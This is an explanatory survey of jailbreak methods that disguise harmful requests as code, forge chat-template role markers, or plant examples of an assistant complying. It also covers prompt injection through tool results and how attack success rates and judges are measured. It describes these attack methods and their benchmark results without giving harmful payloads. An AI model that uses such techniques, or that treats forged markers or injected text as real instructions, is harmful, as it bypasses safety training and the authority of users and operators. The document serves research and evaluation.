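# Code and Chat-Template Markers as Ways Past the Safety Training of Language Models

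## How a chat model reads messages, code and examples

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Companies turn these models into chat assistants by training them further on example conversations. This includes safety training, which teaches the assistant to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do what its safety training should make it refuse. Many jailbreaks rely on persuasion or a made-up scenario. Others rely on the form of the input. The user may write the request as a program, imitate the markers that separate speakers in a chat, or precede the request with invented examples of an assistant complying with such requests. These methods can work because the model receives questions, programs, markers and examples together as one long sequence of numbers, and has to infer from that sequence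 alone what each part is and who wrote it.

### Tokens and the next-token step

Before any text reaches the model, a separate program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens (words, pieces of words or single characters) and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Qwen's *Key Concepts*, the documentation for Alibaba's family of language models, gives the example of "tokenization", which splits into "token" and "ization". A token of English text is roughly three or four characters long. Qwen's vocabulary has 151,643 ordinary tokens, plus a handful that don't represent pieces of language and are important to the discussion below.

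Given the tokens so far, $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *ChatBug* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) writes these probabilities as $p(\cdot \mid x_{1:n})$. The surrounding software picks one token, either the most likely or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, and adds it to the end of the sequence. The model then repeats the calculation on the longer sequence. The loop stops when the model produces an end token or reaches a length limit.

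The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can consider at once. Instructions, earlier messages, documents and the reply in progress all count toward this limit. Qwen's developers trained the Qwen3 models on sequences of 32,768 tokens, on the order of 100,000 characters of English, and extended some of them to 131,072 tokens. For the July 2025 versions, the figures are 262,144 and up to a million.

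### From a chat to a row of numbers

This loop works the same way for conversation as for any other text. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company that hosts most openly released models, explains that a chat model continues a sequence of tokens, like any other model of this type. The conversational structure comes from a chat template, a fixed format that turns a list of messages into one sequence and labels each message with a role, meaning the speaker the template assigns it to. The usual roles are system (standing directions from whoever runs the service), user, assistant (the model's own replies) and tool (results from outside programs).

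OpenAI's guide to "harmony", the template for its open-weight gpt-oss models, includes a chat of two messages. The user asks "What is 2 + 2?" and the model replies "2 + 2 = 4."

The application starts with a plain record of the question, in which the role is "user" and the content is the sum. The template writes a marker that opens the message, the word "user", a marker that ends this heading, the question, and a marker that closes the message. It then opens another message, labels it "assistant", and leaves it unfinished. The model continues from there, and the most likely continuation is an answer. According to Hugging Face, a model that does not get this unfinished message may continue the user's message instead.

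In numbers, the opening marker is 200006, the separator 200008 and the closing marker 200007. Words and digits have lower numbers from the ordinary part of the vocabulary. OpenAI's guide also contains a sample list of numbers that lines up with the model's reply piece by piece, and on that reading the answer looks like this:

| Piece of text | "2" | " +" | " " | "2" | " =" | " " | "4" | "." |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
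| Number | 17 | 659 | 220 | 17 | 314 | 220 | 19 | 13 |

Before answering, the model writes a short message of reasoning in what OpenAI calls the analysis channel. It ends the answer with the marker 200002, at which the server stops the loop. If the user asks a second question, the server drops the old reasoning, adds the new question to the transcript and runs the whole transcript through the model again. That transcript is the model's memory of the first exchange, and any text in it under the assistant's role counts as something the assistant wrote.

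Templates can differ even between models built from the same base. Hugging Face's guide shows two chat models that different developers built from the same Mistral base, one with markers around only the user's messages and the other with a marker for each speaker. Templates also handle tool results differently. In harmony, a tool's result has its own role, labeled with the tool's name. The Qwen3 template formats a tool's result as a special kind of user message, so text from a web page has the same outer markers as the user's own words, and only an inner pair of tags distinguishes them.

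Roles are also ranked. For gpt-oss, OpenAI gives the order, from highest to lowest, as system, developer (the company that builds a product on the model), user, assistant and tool. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher role. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that early models had learned to follow instructions without learning which ones to follow. AI companies have since trained models to use a ranking like this one. Text that a model attributes to the user can therefore direct it in ways that text from a web page should not.

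### One marker, two encodings

The markers in the harmony example are reserved tokens, also called special tokens. These are vocabulary entries that, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), "carry structural meaning rather than linguistic content." But each also has a printed form, a short string of letters and punctuation that anyone can type. Text inside a message that imitates a marker is a forged marker, and how the tokenizer encodes it depends on the tokenizer's settings.

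Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, shows that the tokenizer for Microsoft's Phi-3-mini can encode the typed form of the marker that opens the assistant's turn in two ways. With the default settings, the marker becomes the single reserved token 32001. With one option changed, the same characters become six ordinary tokens (529, 29989, 465, 22137, 29989 and 29958). Both versions decode to the same string. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, describe the same split for Qwen3, where the opening marker is either one reserved token or six ordinary ones. They point out that this complicates incident investigations, because the request and the audit log show the same characters in both cases. Only the token numbers differ, and whoever runs the server controls those.

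This can matter even without an attacker. The Qwen tokenizer notes hosted on Mintlify, a documentation site, give the example of a line of code that prints the end-of-document marker. Encoded as plain text, the line becomes eight ordinary tokens. If the tokenizer instead converts the marker to its special token, the line becomes four tokens, one of which is the real end-of-document token in the middle of the program.

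Edelman and colleagues describe modern templates as designed so that reserved tokens can enter only through the template, never through a message. Mistral's software follows this design for the marker that starts a sequence by adding its number directly, so the tokenizer never handles the marker as text. However, Zhan and colleagues report that vLLM, a widely used program for serving open models, passes a marker typed inside a tool's result to the model as the reserved token. They also report that the usual protective option misses some tool markers in about half of the tokenizer configurations they audited. Qwen's default was originally safe, but its developers changed it because it conflicted with common practice, according to a copy of their note on Hugging Face.

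The comparison in Willison's title comes from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and refers to an old problem with databases. A website takes a name that a visitor types and pastes it, between quotation marks, into a command in the database language SQL. If the name contains a quotation mark, the database treats that mark as the end of the name and the rest as part of the command. Programmers deal with this by escaping the input, which means marking the visitor's quotation mark as an ordinary character, or by using a parameterised query, which sends the command and the name to the database separately. Encoding a typed marker as ordinary tokens resembles escaping because it keeps every character but removes the string's official function.

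The resemblance is limited. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that a parameterised query prevents injection because the database engine can then never interpret the input as an instruction, whereas a language model only predicts the next token and doesn't handle instructions and data separately. A marker spelled out in six ordinary tokens still looks like a marker, and a model that has learned to track speakers partly by how text looks may treat it as one. Edelman and colleagues find that models often do. Correct encoding therefore removes only one of the signals that a model can read as a change of speaker.

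### Refusal as a learned tendency

In pre-training, a model learns to predict a very large body of text. The resulting base model has no particular tendency to answer questions or to decline them. Developers then fine-tune it on conversations formatted with the chat template. Jiang and colleagues name two usual methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce good sample replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies, and training makes the preferred kind more probable. Safety training uses the same methods, with harmful requests as the prompts and refusals as the desired replies.

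After safety training, a request that resembles those in the training data makes the tokens that begin a refusal very likely and the tokens that begin an answer very unlikely. The model contains no list of forbidden topics and no step that checks a request against one.

Suppose a developer trains a model never to name the colour green. A filter outside the model that deletes the word "green" from every reply is a software rule, so it catches the word in any context but always misses "the colour of grass". The trained model is less predictable. It will probably avoid the indirect description too, because it has learned something of the general idea, but it may still use the word itself in a setting unlike those it was trained on. Operators do put filters around their models, but these are separate programs with their own failures.

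Responses to plain, undisguised requests show this tendency. Jiang and colleagues gave eight models 520 harmful instructions as a baseline, with no attack. The 7-billion-parameter Mistral model complied with 24.0% of them (about 125), and the Llama-2 model of the same size with 0.4% (about two). These figures are attack success rates, the share of test requests for which an attempt counts as having worked. Here, any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success. When a second model judged the replies, the rates were 22.9% and zero. All the models date from 2024 or before, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The difference between Mistral and Llama-2 is more informative, because both were fine-tuned chat models and neither had a rule to enforce.

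The tendency can also vary within one model. OpenAI warns developers that it did not train gpt-oss to the same safety standard in its reasoning as in its final answers, and advises them not to show the reasoning to users. The same weights produce both kinds of text, but the amount of safety training differs between them. Most safety training uses ordinary conversation, so a request in an unusual form tests how well the tendency carries over to other kinds of text. Researchers still disagree about why it sometimes doesn't.

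### Two senses of running a program

People say that a model "ran" code in two different situations. In one, the model predicts what the program would output. For example, if a capable model is given a few lines of code that add the whole numbers from 1 to 10 and is asked what they print, it will write 55. It does this without executing the loop, by producing the most likely continuation of the text that contains the program. It may write out the intermediate sums first, but those are predictions too. The prediction is usually right for short, familiar programs, but it can be wrong for long or unusual ones and still be stated just as confidently.

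In the other situation, a code interpreter executes the program. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to use a Python interpreter as a tool. The model writes a message addressed to the tool and ends it with a reserved token that marks a call. The server stops generating at that token, separate software runs the tool, and the server adds the result to the transcript as a tool message. The model then resumes from there. If no tool is connected, the model can still write the program, but nothing executes it. vLLM's *GPT OSS*, a guide to serving these models, describes an endpoint where this happens: the server returns the model's reasoning and final text without invoking any tool.

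What a refusal has to prevent depends on whether the model simulates a program or an interpreter runs it. When a user asks a model to simulate a program, the output is text subject to the same learned tendency as any other reply. In the example of the forbidden colour, if the program's correct output is that colour's name, a faithful simulation names it, so simulating the code accurately conflicts with the training to avoid the word. A program run by an interpreter can also alter files or contact other machines, if the operator allows it. The operator can forbid these actions in the interpreter's settings, and that rule does not depend on what the model is inclined to write.

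### Learning from examples in the prompt

A demonstration is an example exchange placed in the prompt for the model to imitate. Suppose a prompt lists "plum: dax", "turnip: wug", "cherry: dax" and "leek: wug", and ends with "pear:". Although the prompt doesn't explain these nonsense labels, a model will very likely write "dax", because that continues the pattern of labeling fruit "dax" and vegetables "wug". The examples don't change the model's weights, and without the list the model wouldn't use these labels.

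Researchers call this in-context learning. Pre-training is enough to produce it, without chat training, because text of all kinds tends to continue in the pattern it began with. Qwen recommends its base models, which have not learned the chat template, for in-context learning.

In a chat model, examples can sit inside one message or appear as earlier turns. Developers routinely supply past turns as a list of roles and contents, and the template treats invented turns the same way as real ones. Developers can also supply the start of the reply. Hugging Face calls this prefilling and recommends it for cases such as forcing an answer into a data format, where the model continues from the first few characters.

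All of this is useful, but it can conflict with refusal. If the transcript shows the assistant naming the forbidden colour several times, the pattern makes another mention more likely, while the safety training makes it less likely. Which influence is stronger has to be tested, and the number of examples may matter. That number is limited by the context window. A window of 8,192 tokens has room for about 80 demonstrations of 100 tokens each, and fewer once the question and reply are included.

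### Jailbreak and prompt injection

The terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" overlap in everyday use, but the two attacks on language models are most simply distinguished by who wrote the offending text and whose rules it breaks. In a jailbreak, the user writes text that breaks the rules the model's developer tried to instil through safety training. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides an instruction in material the model reads, such as a web page. The user is usually the victim, since the model follows the hidden instruction instead of doing what the user asked. In David C's example, a recruiter has a model score job applications, one of which contains concealed text telling the model to approve the candidate.

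Usage in the literature is less settled than this. Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. His definition, as quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, requires an application to join untrusted text to a trusted prompt, and it counts the user's input as untrusted. By that definition, a user who overrides an application's instructions has committed a prompt injection. Other writers call the hidden-text case "indirect" prompt injection to distinguish it.

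Attackers use forged markers in both jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user can imitate the assistant's turn so that the model seems to have already begun to comply. In a prompt injection, an attacker can format text on a web page as a user turn to give it the user's authority. Both attacks aim at role spoofing, which means making a model attribute text to a speaker who did not write it. However, results for one attack do not transfer directly to the other. Edelman and colleagues note that a model might accept an injected instruction as the user's and still decline it, because it would have declined the same instruction from the real user. They do not count this as a failure of the spoofing, but it would be a failure for a jailbreak, since safety training would have held. A high success rate for injected instructions is therefore evidence that a model mistakes the speaker,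 but only weak evidence about whether it can be made to do what it normally refuses.

In a code-form request, the attacker asks for content the model would normally refuse to provide, either as a program's output or as the missing part of a program. An attacker can also forge the markers the model uses to identify who wrote each part of the text. A third method is to plant examples in which the assistant complies with such requests, which gives the model a pattern to continue.

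## How attack success is counted

To measure an attack success rate, researchers apply the attack to each request in a list of harmful requests, and a judge marks each of the model's replies as a success or a failure. The judge can be a person, a simple rule or another model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the name is slightly misleading, because the rate counts requests rather than attempts. If a researcher tries each request ten times and one success is enough, a request that fails nine times and succeeds once counts as a success. The rate therefore depends on the list, the judge and the number of tries, as well as on the attack and the model.

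### The requests

Zou and colleagues released AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful instructions, in 2023. Many studies run only a subset of 50, which costs less and leaves out many near-duplicates in the full list. HarmBench, another common choice, has 400 requests in its test set, labeled by subject and type, so researchers can check whether an attack works better for some kinds of harm than others.

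A model shouldn't necessarily refuse every request on such a list. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at 160 requests from a large comparison of jailbreaks. Even without an attack, these requests had "succeeded" 31% to 52% of the time, depending on the model. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. The reviewers thought that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests in the political category. A high rate on a list like this may just mean that the model answered acceptable questions.

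### Tests for agents

An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out tasks, such as reading web pages or sending email. Zhan and colleagues use two benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, to test whether agents obey prompt injections. InjecAgent gives the agent a tool result that contains a planted instruction, and checks whether the agent then calls the tool the attacker wanted. Some of the instructions ask for a harmful action and others for the user's private data. AgentDojo runs a complete task over several turns and checks whether the agent achieves the attacker's goal.

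Suppose the planted text tells an agent in a design program to paint the kitchen wall green. If the agent calls the paint tool but picks the wrong wall, the attack would count as a success under InjecAgent's rule and as a failure under AgentDojo's. Success rates from the two benchmarks are therefore not directly comparable. An advantage of both is that they are based on the agent's actions, so nobody has to decide whether text is harmful.

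### Three kinds of judge

The method of judging written replies that takes the least compute is a program that searches for stock refusal phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot" and counts every reply without one as a success. It always gives the same verdict on the same reply. But *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) notes that a reply can avoid these phrases and still contain nothing useful.

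A second option is a trained classifier. HarmBench's is a Llama 2 model fine-tuned to read a description of a harmful behaviour and a reply, and to decide whether the reply is an example of that behaviour. Some researchers instead use moderation classifiers, which estimate whether a text is harmful in general. This doesn't measure whether the reply answers the request, since an abusive reply may not answer it and a polite one may answer it fully.

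The third option is to give a general-purpose language model written instructions for judging replies. JailbreakBench uses the model to give one overall verdict. StrongReject first checks for a refusal and then scores how specific and convincing the reply is. JADES splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores the reply on each.

The counting method can greatly change the measured success rate. Jiang and colleagues sent AdvBench's 520 requests to Vicuna, an open chat model, after removing all the template's markers. Refusal-phrase matching gave a success rate of 90.6% (about 471 requests). Llama Guard 2, a moderation classifier built on the Llama 3 language model, gave 40.4% (about 210) on the same test, so the two methods must disagree on at least 260 replies.

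A likely reason is that a model without the markers sometimes continues the user's message instead of answering it, producing text that contains neither a refusal nor anything harmful. The two rates can't confirm this, and Llama Guard 2 may also have missed some harmful replies. The gap between the rates also varies, so subtracting 50 points from other phrase-matching results wouldn't reliably correct them. When Jiang and colleagues supplied the opening words of Vicuna's reply, the rates were 98.5% and 89.4%, a gap of about 9 points.

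### How often judges are wrong

Mu compared six judges with human labels on two sets of replies. On the first set, JADES agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time, and HarmBench's classifier agreed with them 88.3% of the time. JADES also came first on the second set, which is reassuring because its developers had built the first set.

The second set has 330 replies from GPT-4o mini, none of them an outright refusal. Human labelers counted 73 as successful jailbreaks. JailbreakBench's judge classified 85.5% of the replies correctly, but labeling every reply a failure would have been correct for 78%. The error rates that Mu reports imply that the judge flagged about 85 replies as successes, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 real successes. Because these two kinds of error partly cancel, the judge would report a success rate of 26%, close to the human figure of 22%. The errors may not cancel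 for another attack or model.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that four common judges did much worse, little better than chance, when checked against 6,642 human labels on replies from four open models under five attacks. HarmBench's classifier was right only 45% of the time on one model's replies to plain requests. This is compatible with Mu's 88%, because people labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This removed the plain refusals, which are easy to judge, and kept the replies that had fooled at least one judge. By the paper's counts, people considered 1,437 of the flagged replies harmful and 5,205 harmless, but the percentages printed beside those counts are swapped, so the share of false alarms is uncertain.

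Judge errors can also make two equally safe models look different. Chouldechova and colleagues write the success rate that a study should expect to measure as

$$\text{expected rate} = \text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1-\alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is the true rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, an attack truly works half the time on each of two models, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. If it catches 76% of successes on the first model and wrongly flags 16% of failures, the expected rate is 46%. If the figures for the second model are 90% and 30%, the expected rate is 60%. A reader would conclude that the second model is less safe, when only the judge's mistakes differ.

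One partial remedy is to report results from several judges. *ShallowDefend* (2026) finds only moderate correlation between judges' verdicts on individual replies and warns against treating any single judge's success rate as the true one. In *MultiBreak* (2026), two recently published judges give success rates about 30% apart on two of the models tested. Agreement between judges doesn't guarantee accuracy, however. *A Coin Flip for Safety* identifies requests on which the judges were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong.

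### Fifty requests is a small sample

Even with a perfect judge, a rate depends partly on which requests happen to be on the list. Suppose an attack succeeds on 48 of 50 requests, or 96%. Another 50 requests of the same kind would probably give a somewhat different figure. The Wilson interval is a standard estimate of the range in which the underlying rate plausibly lies. If $\hat p$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of requests and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

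$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 48 successes in 50, this gives about 87% to 99%. (The simpler textbook formula, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives an upper end of 101%.) For 499 successes in 520, also 96%, the interval is narrower, about 94% to 97%.

A second attack that succeeds on 44 of the 50 requests has an interval of about 76% to 94%, which overlaps the first attack's interval. A gap of eight points on 50 requests is therefore weak evidence that one attack is better. Comparing the two attacks request by request is more sensitive. Zhan and colleagues do this for pairs of prompts, repeat each run three to five times, and accept a difference only if it is statistically significant in every run. They set the model to always pick its most likely token, but they still repeat the runs because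 the way a server groups requests changes the rounding in its arithmetic and can change the output.

The interval also assumes that the requests are independent, so near-duplicates make it too narrow. It does not account for judge errors.

### Repeated tries

Because of the random draw between tokens, an attack that fails once may work on the next attempt. If each try succeeds with probability $p$ and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is

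$$1-(1-p)^K$$

An attack that works 40% of the time on a single try succeeds at least once in three independent tries with probability $1 - 0.6^3$, or 78%, even though the attack and the model are the same.

The formula applies to a single request and not necessarily to an average over a list. Three tries give a 78% success rate if an attack has a 40% chance on every request, but only 40% if it always works on 40% of the requests and never on the rest. Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect in tests of two Llama 2 models. When they increased the randomness of the output, the success rate for a single try stayed near 20% over most of the range. The rate for at least one success in 49 tries rose, because more of the requests had moved from almost no chance of success to a small one.

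Giving one method more tries than another can make published comparisons unfair. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported 89% success for its new method and 31% for an older one. The new method was scored on the best of 392 replies to each request, and the older one on a single reply. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance per try becomes a 98% chance of at least one success. They also sent 160 requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, without a jailbreak, and their judge counted at least one success for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in an earlier comparison had reached 88% on the same model, although with a different judge.

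More tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies would flag at least one out of 50 such replies about 92% of the time, if its errors were independent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* shows the effect with Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of each request and keeps the reply a judge rates most likely to be harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

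### Whether the answers are any good

A reply can comply with a request and still be wrong. If a model that must never name the colour of grass answers "purple", it has broken its rule without giving the user the information. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes definitions of attack success that range from any reply that isn't a refusal to a correct, complete and usable answer. Its own test is strict and requires the reply to be relevant, factually correct and complete enough, with any steps in a workable order. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a looser definition for its human labels, which count a willing but mistaken answer as harmful. The loose definition is suited to testing whether safety training worked, and the strict one to estimating how much help an attacker gets.

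Checking dangerous answers takes expertise, so Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, used questions with known answers. They made models refuse ordinary mathematics and multiple-choice biology questions, either through an instruction or through fine-tuning, and then applied eight types of jailbreak. The "jailbreak tax" is the fraction of the model's original accuracy that is missing from the answers it gives after a jailbreak:

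$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy when jailbroken}}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

The attack that reduced accuracy the most was PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the request. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model normally solves about 94% of the school mathematics problems, but only about 8% of its jailbroken answers were right under PAIR, a relative drop of 91%. Planting 50 to 200 demonstrations in the prompt reduced accuracy only a little, but on the biology questions it got past the refusal less than 20% of the time. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between how often a jailbreak works and how good the answers are, so a success rate can't be used to measure usefulness.

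They also found that larger Llama models lost about as much accuracy as smaller ones. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, report the opposite for Claude models made by Anthropic, their employer. Over 28 jailbreaks and five sets of mainly biology questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning lost 7.7%.

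The two studies tested different attacks as well as different models. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks in the Anthropic study hide the request in a cipher, which weaker models often can't decode. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best score, as a determined attacker might. They advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model's answers much worse, and their results are the better guide to recent models. But multiple-choice questions are an easier test than a long project. In a preliminary trial on a multi-step task, the average loss was 40%, even for a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful.

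### A model and a product

In most of these experiments, researchers send a prompt to a model alone and read what it writes. A product adds software that may check the request before the model receives it, check the reply before the user sees it, and suspend accounts that keep sending harmful requests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out companies' closed models partly because of such suspensions. A product also controls the chat template. For the Vicuna test, Jiang and colleagues had to remove the markers themselves, and they could not repeat the test on Gemini or Claude because the companies' interfaces didn't allow it.

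Suppose a model complies with 40 of 100 requests and a filter blocks 36 of those replies. The success rate is 40% for the model and 4% for the product. The product's rate measures what its users could obtain, but the model's rate matters more for an open model, which anyone can download and run without the filter. Zhu and colleagues found that Anthropic's filters stopped most, but not all, of the jailbreaks in their collection. Multiplying one study's success rate by another study's filter failure rate is unreliable, because a filter may catch the attacks that work best on a model more or less often than it catches other attacks.

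## Experiments with requests written as code

A user who writes a request as code wants the same answer as someone who asks a plain question. But the words that reveal this are in the program's data, names and comments, and the message appears to be about programming.

The model trained never to name the colour green would probably decline the plain question "What colour is grass?" A user could instead send an unfinished program for a garden catalogue, in which the entry for grass has a height and a sowing month but no colour, and ask the model to complete the entry. The message contains no question about colour, but a correct entry has to include the forbidden word. In a simulation version, the program would store the question in separate pieces, and the user would ask what the program prints once the question has been answered. The model would then have to join the pieces before it could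 answer.

No interpreter runs these programs, and the answer is usually ordinary prose that happens to sit inside one.

When a user writes a request as a program instead of a question, the message looks less like the conversations used in safety training. The model also has a new task that it can only do well by including what it should withhold. Most published attacks also add plain-English instructions about how the model should respond, sometimes including an order not to refuse, so a high success rate doesn't show which part of the attack was responsible.

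### Early experiments

Kang, Li and colleagues (2023) observed in *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs* that ChatGPT and related OpenAI models could follow small programs written partly in English. The models could store text under a name, join two pieces of text, carry out steps in order, and choose between steps depending on a condition. Kang and colleagues reasoned that a user could therefore borrow a method from malware writers, who sometimes split a malicious program into parts that look innocent separately.

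The researchers wrote 25 scenarios, five each for hate speech, conspiracy theories, phishing, scams and fake product promotion, and tried them on OpenAI's service. The published success rate of 92% for split text covers only 12 scenarios, 11 of which got through, because the other 13 met no resistance even as plain requests. An attempt counted as a success if it triggered neither of OpenAI's content filters and produced a usable reply. The rate therefore describes a product's defences in early 2023, not how harmful the replies were. By the time of publication OpenAI had blocked many of the exact prompts, although modified versions still worked. Two other methods in the same paper reached 100%, but neither depends on code.

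A year later, two teams built methods that they could apply to any request without writing a new prompt by hand, and tested them directly on models. *CodeChameleon* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2024) rearranges the words of a request by a rule, then puts the result in a program for the model to complete, along with a function that describes how to reverse the rule. The team sent 820 harmful requests, including all 520 from AdvBench, to seven models and used GPT-4 as the judge. The success rate averaged 77.5% across the models, with a low of 65.4% on the larger of two Vicuna models and a high of 86.6% on GPT-4-1106. The best of six older methods averaged 48.6%.

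Vicuna was an exception to this ranking. It had little resistance to older attacks. On the smaller Vicuna model, one of them succeeded 98.4% of the time, while CodeChameleon succeeded only 68.7% of the time. Lv and colleagues attribute this to Vicuna's weaker coding ability. A model has to follow the program to answer the request inside it, so a low success rate may reflect a lack of skill rather than better safety training.

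Their check on the decoding step shows that a model only loosely "runs" such a program. No Llama 2 model reproduced the original request word for word in more than 14% of cases under any rule. A second model, which compared meanings instead of exact words, accepted 86% to 97% of the reconstructions. In the grass example, the model might recover "What is the colour of grass?" instead of the original wording. That would be an error for a computer executing the function, but the model can still answer the question.

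Lv and colleagues also tested whether code was necessary by giving three Llama 2 models the same requests with either code-style or plain-text instructions. Unscrambled requests rarely worked in either style. Scrambling the words raised the success rate by 24 points with text instructions and by 63 points with code instructions. This is good evidence that code adds something when the words are scrambled, at least for those models. The full CodeChameleon prompt also includes wording that discourages refusal, so its 77.5% average success rate doesn't measure the effect of code alone.

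### Distance from ordinary language

In *CodeAttack*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety training weakens as a request looks less like ordinary language. They asked models to complete a program that contained the request and an empty list for the answer. The program stored the request as an intact sentence, as separate words in their normal order, or as separate words in reverse order. They sent all 520 AdvBench requests to eight models, once each. GPT-4 judged the replies, and in a separate check it agreed with the majority of human raters 95% of the time.

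| Success rate (%) | Intact sentence | Separate words | Reversed words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 94 | 92 | 84 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 22 | 28 | 80 |
| GPT-4-1106 | 12 | 32 | 81 |
| Claude-1 | 89 | 87 | 84 |
| Claude-2 | 24 | 36 | 84 |
| Llama-2-7b | 33 | 88 | 54 |
| Llama-2-70b | 40 | 90 | 70 |
| CodeLlama-70b | 93 | 93 | 82 |
| Published average | 51 | 68 | 78 |

Ren and colleagues conclude from the averages that safety training carries over less well as the input moves away from natural language, but only some of the models fit this pattern. The attack success rate rose at each step away from natural language for the two versions of GPT-4 and for Claude-2. GPT-3.5, Claude-1 and CodeLlama were already near 90% with the intact sentence, and their rates fell slightly with reversed words. The two Llama-2 models were most vulnerable to the intermediate format.

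A likely reason is that distance makes a model less likely to refuse a request but also less able to understand it. Ren and colleagues found that the smaller models often misread the reversed version and took the first word as the whole task. Their best-known claim, that CodeAttack gets past every model's safety training more than 80% of the time, relies on choosing the most successful storage method for each model. No single method exceeded 80% on every model, and the best figure for GPT-4-0613 is exactly 80%.

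Several smaller tests used 50 of the requests. One put a harmless sorting program in front of an ordinary English request, and the success rate on GPT-4-1106 and Claude-2 stayed at 0%. When the same program was added to a code-form request, the rate rose from 32% to 42% on GPT-4-1106 and from 36% to 54% on Claude-2. These increases are only five and nine requests, so the first could easily be due to chance. The 0% results are more informative. Putting code next to an English request had no effect, so the request itself had to be part of the programming task.

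The main experiment used the program's structure to show the model how to recover the request. Another test used English comments instead. With the request stored as an intact sentence, the rate on Claude-2 fell from 24% to 2%. GPT-4 and Claude-2 sometimes replaced the harmful request with a harmless one and answered that, for example by listing healthy eating habits. A judge that only searches for refusal phrases would count such a reply as a success.

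Ren and colleagues also had GPT-4 translate the program from Python into other programming languages. Switching to Go, which is less common than Python in public code collections, raised the rate on Claude-2 from 24% to 74%. They suggest that safety training carries over least to programming languages that are rare in the training data. The evidence for this is weak, because GPT-3.5 and Claude-1 were already at 90% or more in Python and barely changed, and the translation may have altered other features of the prompt.

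### EquaCode and CodeMimicry

*EquaCode* (Liang, Huang and Chen, 2025) combines code with mathematics. It restates the request as an equation in words, with the answer as the unknown, and asks the model to solve it by completing a program. With one query per AdvBench request, the success rate averaged 78.98% over six models. It averaged 91.19% on the five OpenAI models but was only 17.88% on Llama-3.1-405B, where no method in the comparison exceeded 27.5%. Adding four more models raises EquaCode's average to 86.98%. (The paper's introduction gives 84.95%, which does not match its tables.) Liang and colleagues report that the combination works better than the equation or the code alone, so code completion explains only part of this attack's success too.

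The broadest comparison of code-form attacks comes from September 2026. Liang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *CodeMimicry*, share two authors with the EquaCode paper. Earlier methods insert every request into the same template, whereas CodeMimicry uses a second model to write a new unfinished program for each request. If the attempt fails, the second model sees the reply and the judge's score and revises the program, up to a limit of five attempts. The researchers tested this method and ten others on eight models, using 50 AdvBench requests. The four attacks built on code completion gave these success rates:

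| Success rate (%) | CodeAttack | EquaCode | CodeChameleon | CodeMimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36 | 82 | 94 | 90 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5-chat | 6 | 84 | 94 | 96 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | 84 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 | 24 | 70 | 90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20 | 94 | 98 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62 | 70 | 48 | 96 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44 | 88 | 80 | 98 |
| Published average | 28.25 | 78.25 | 85 | 96.25 |

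The models differ widely, and their ranking changes from attack to attack. Llama 3.1 70B was the most vulnerable of the eight to CodeAttack and the least vulnerable to CodeChameleon. This suggests that vulnerability depends a lot on the particular program and wording, and on how well each model's training covers them. A single general weakness to code would make the same models do badly against every code-form attack. Claude Sonnet 4 comes closest to general resistance, with the lowest or joint-lowest rate in three of the four columns.

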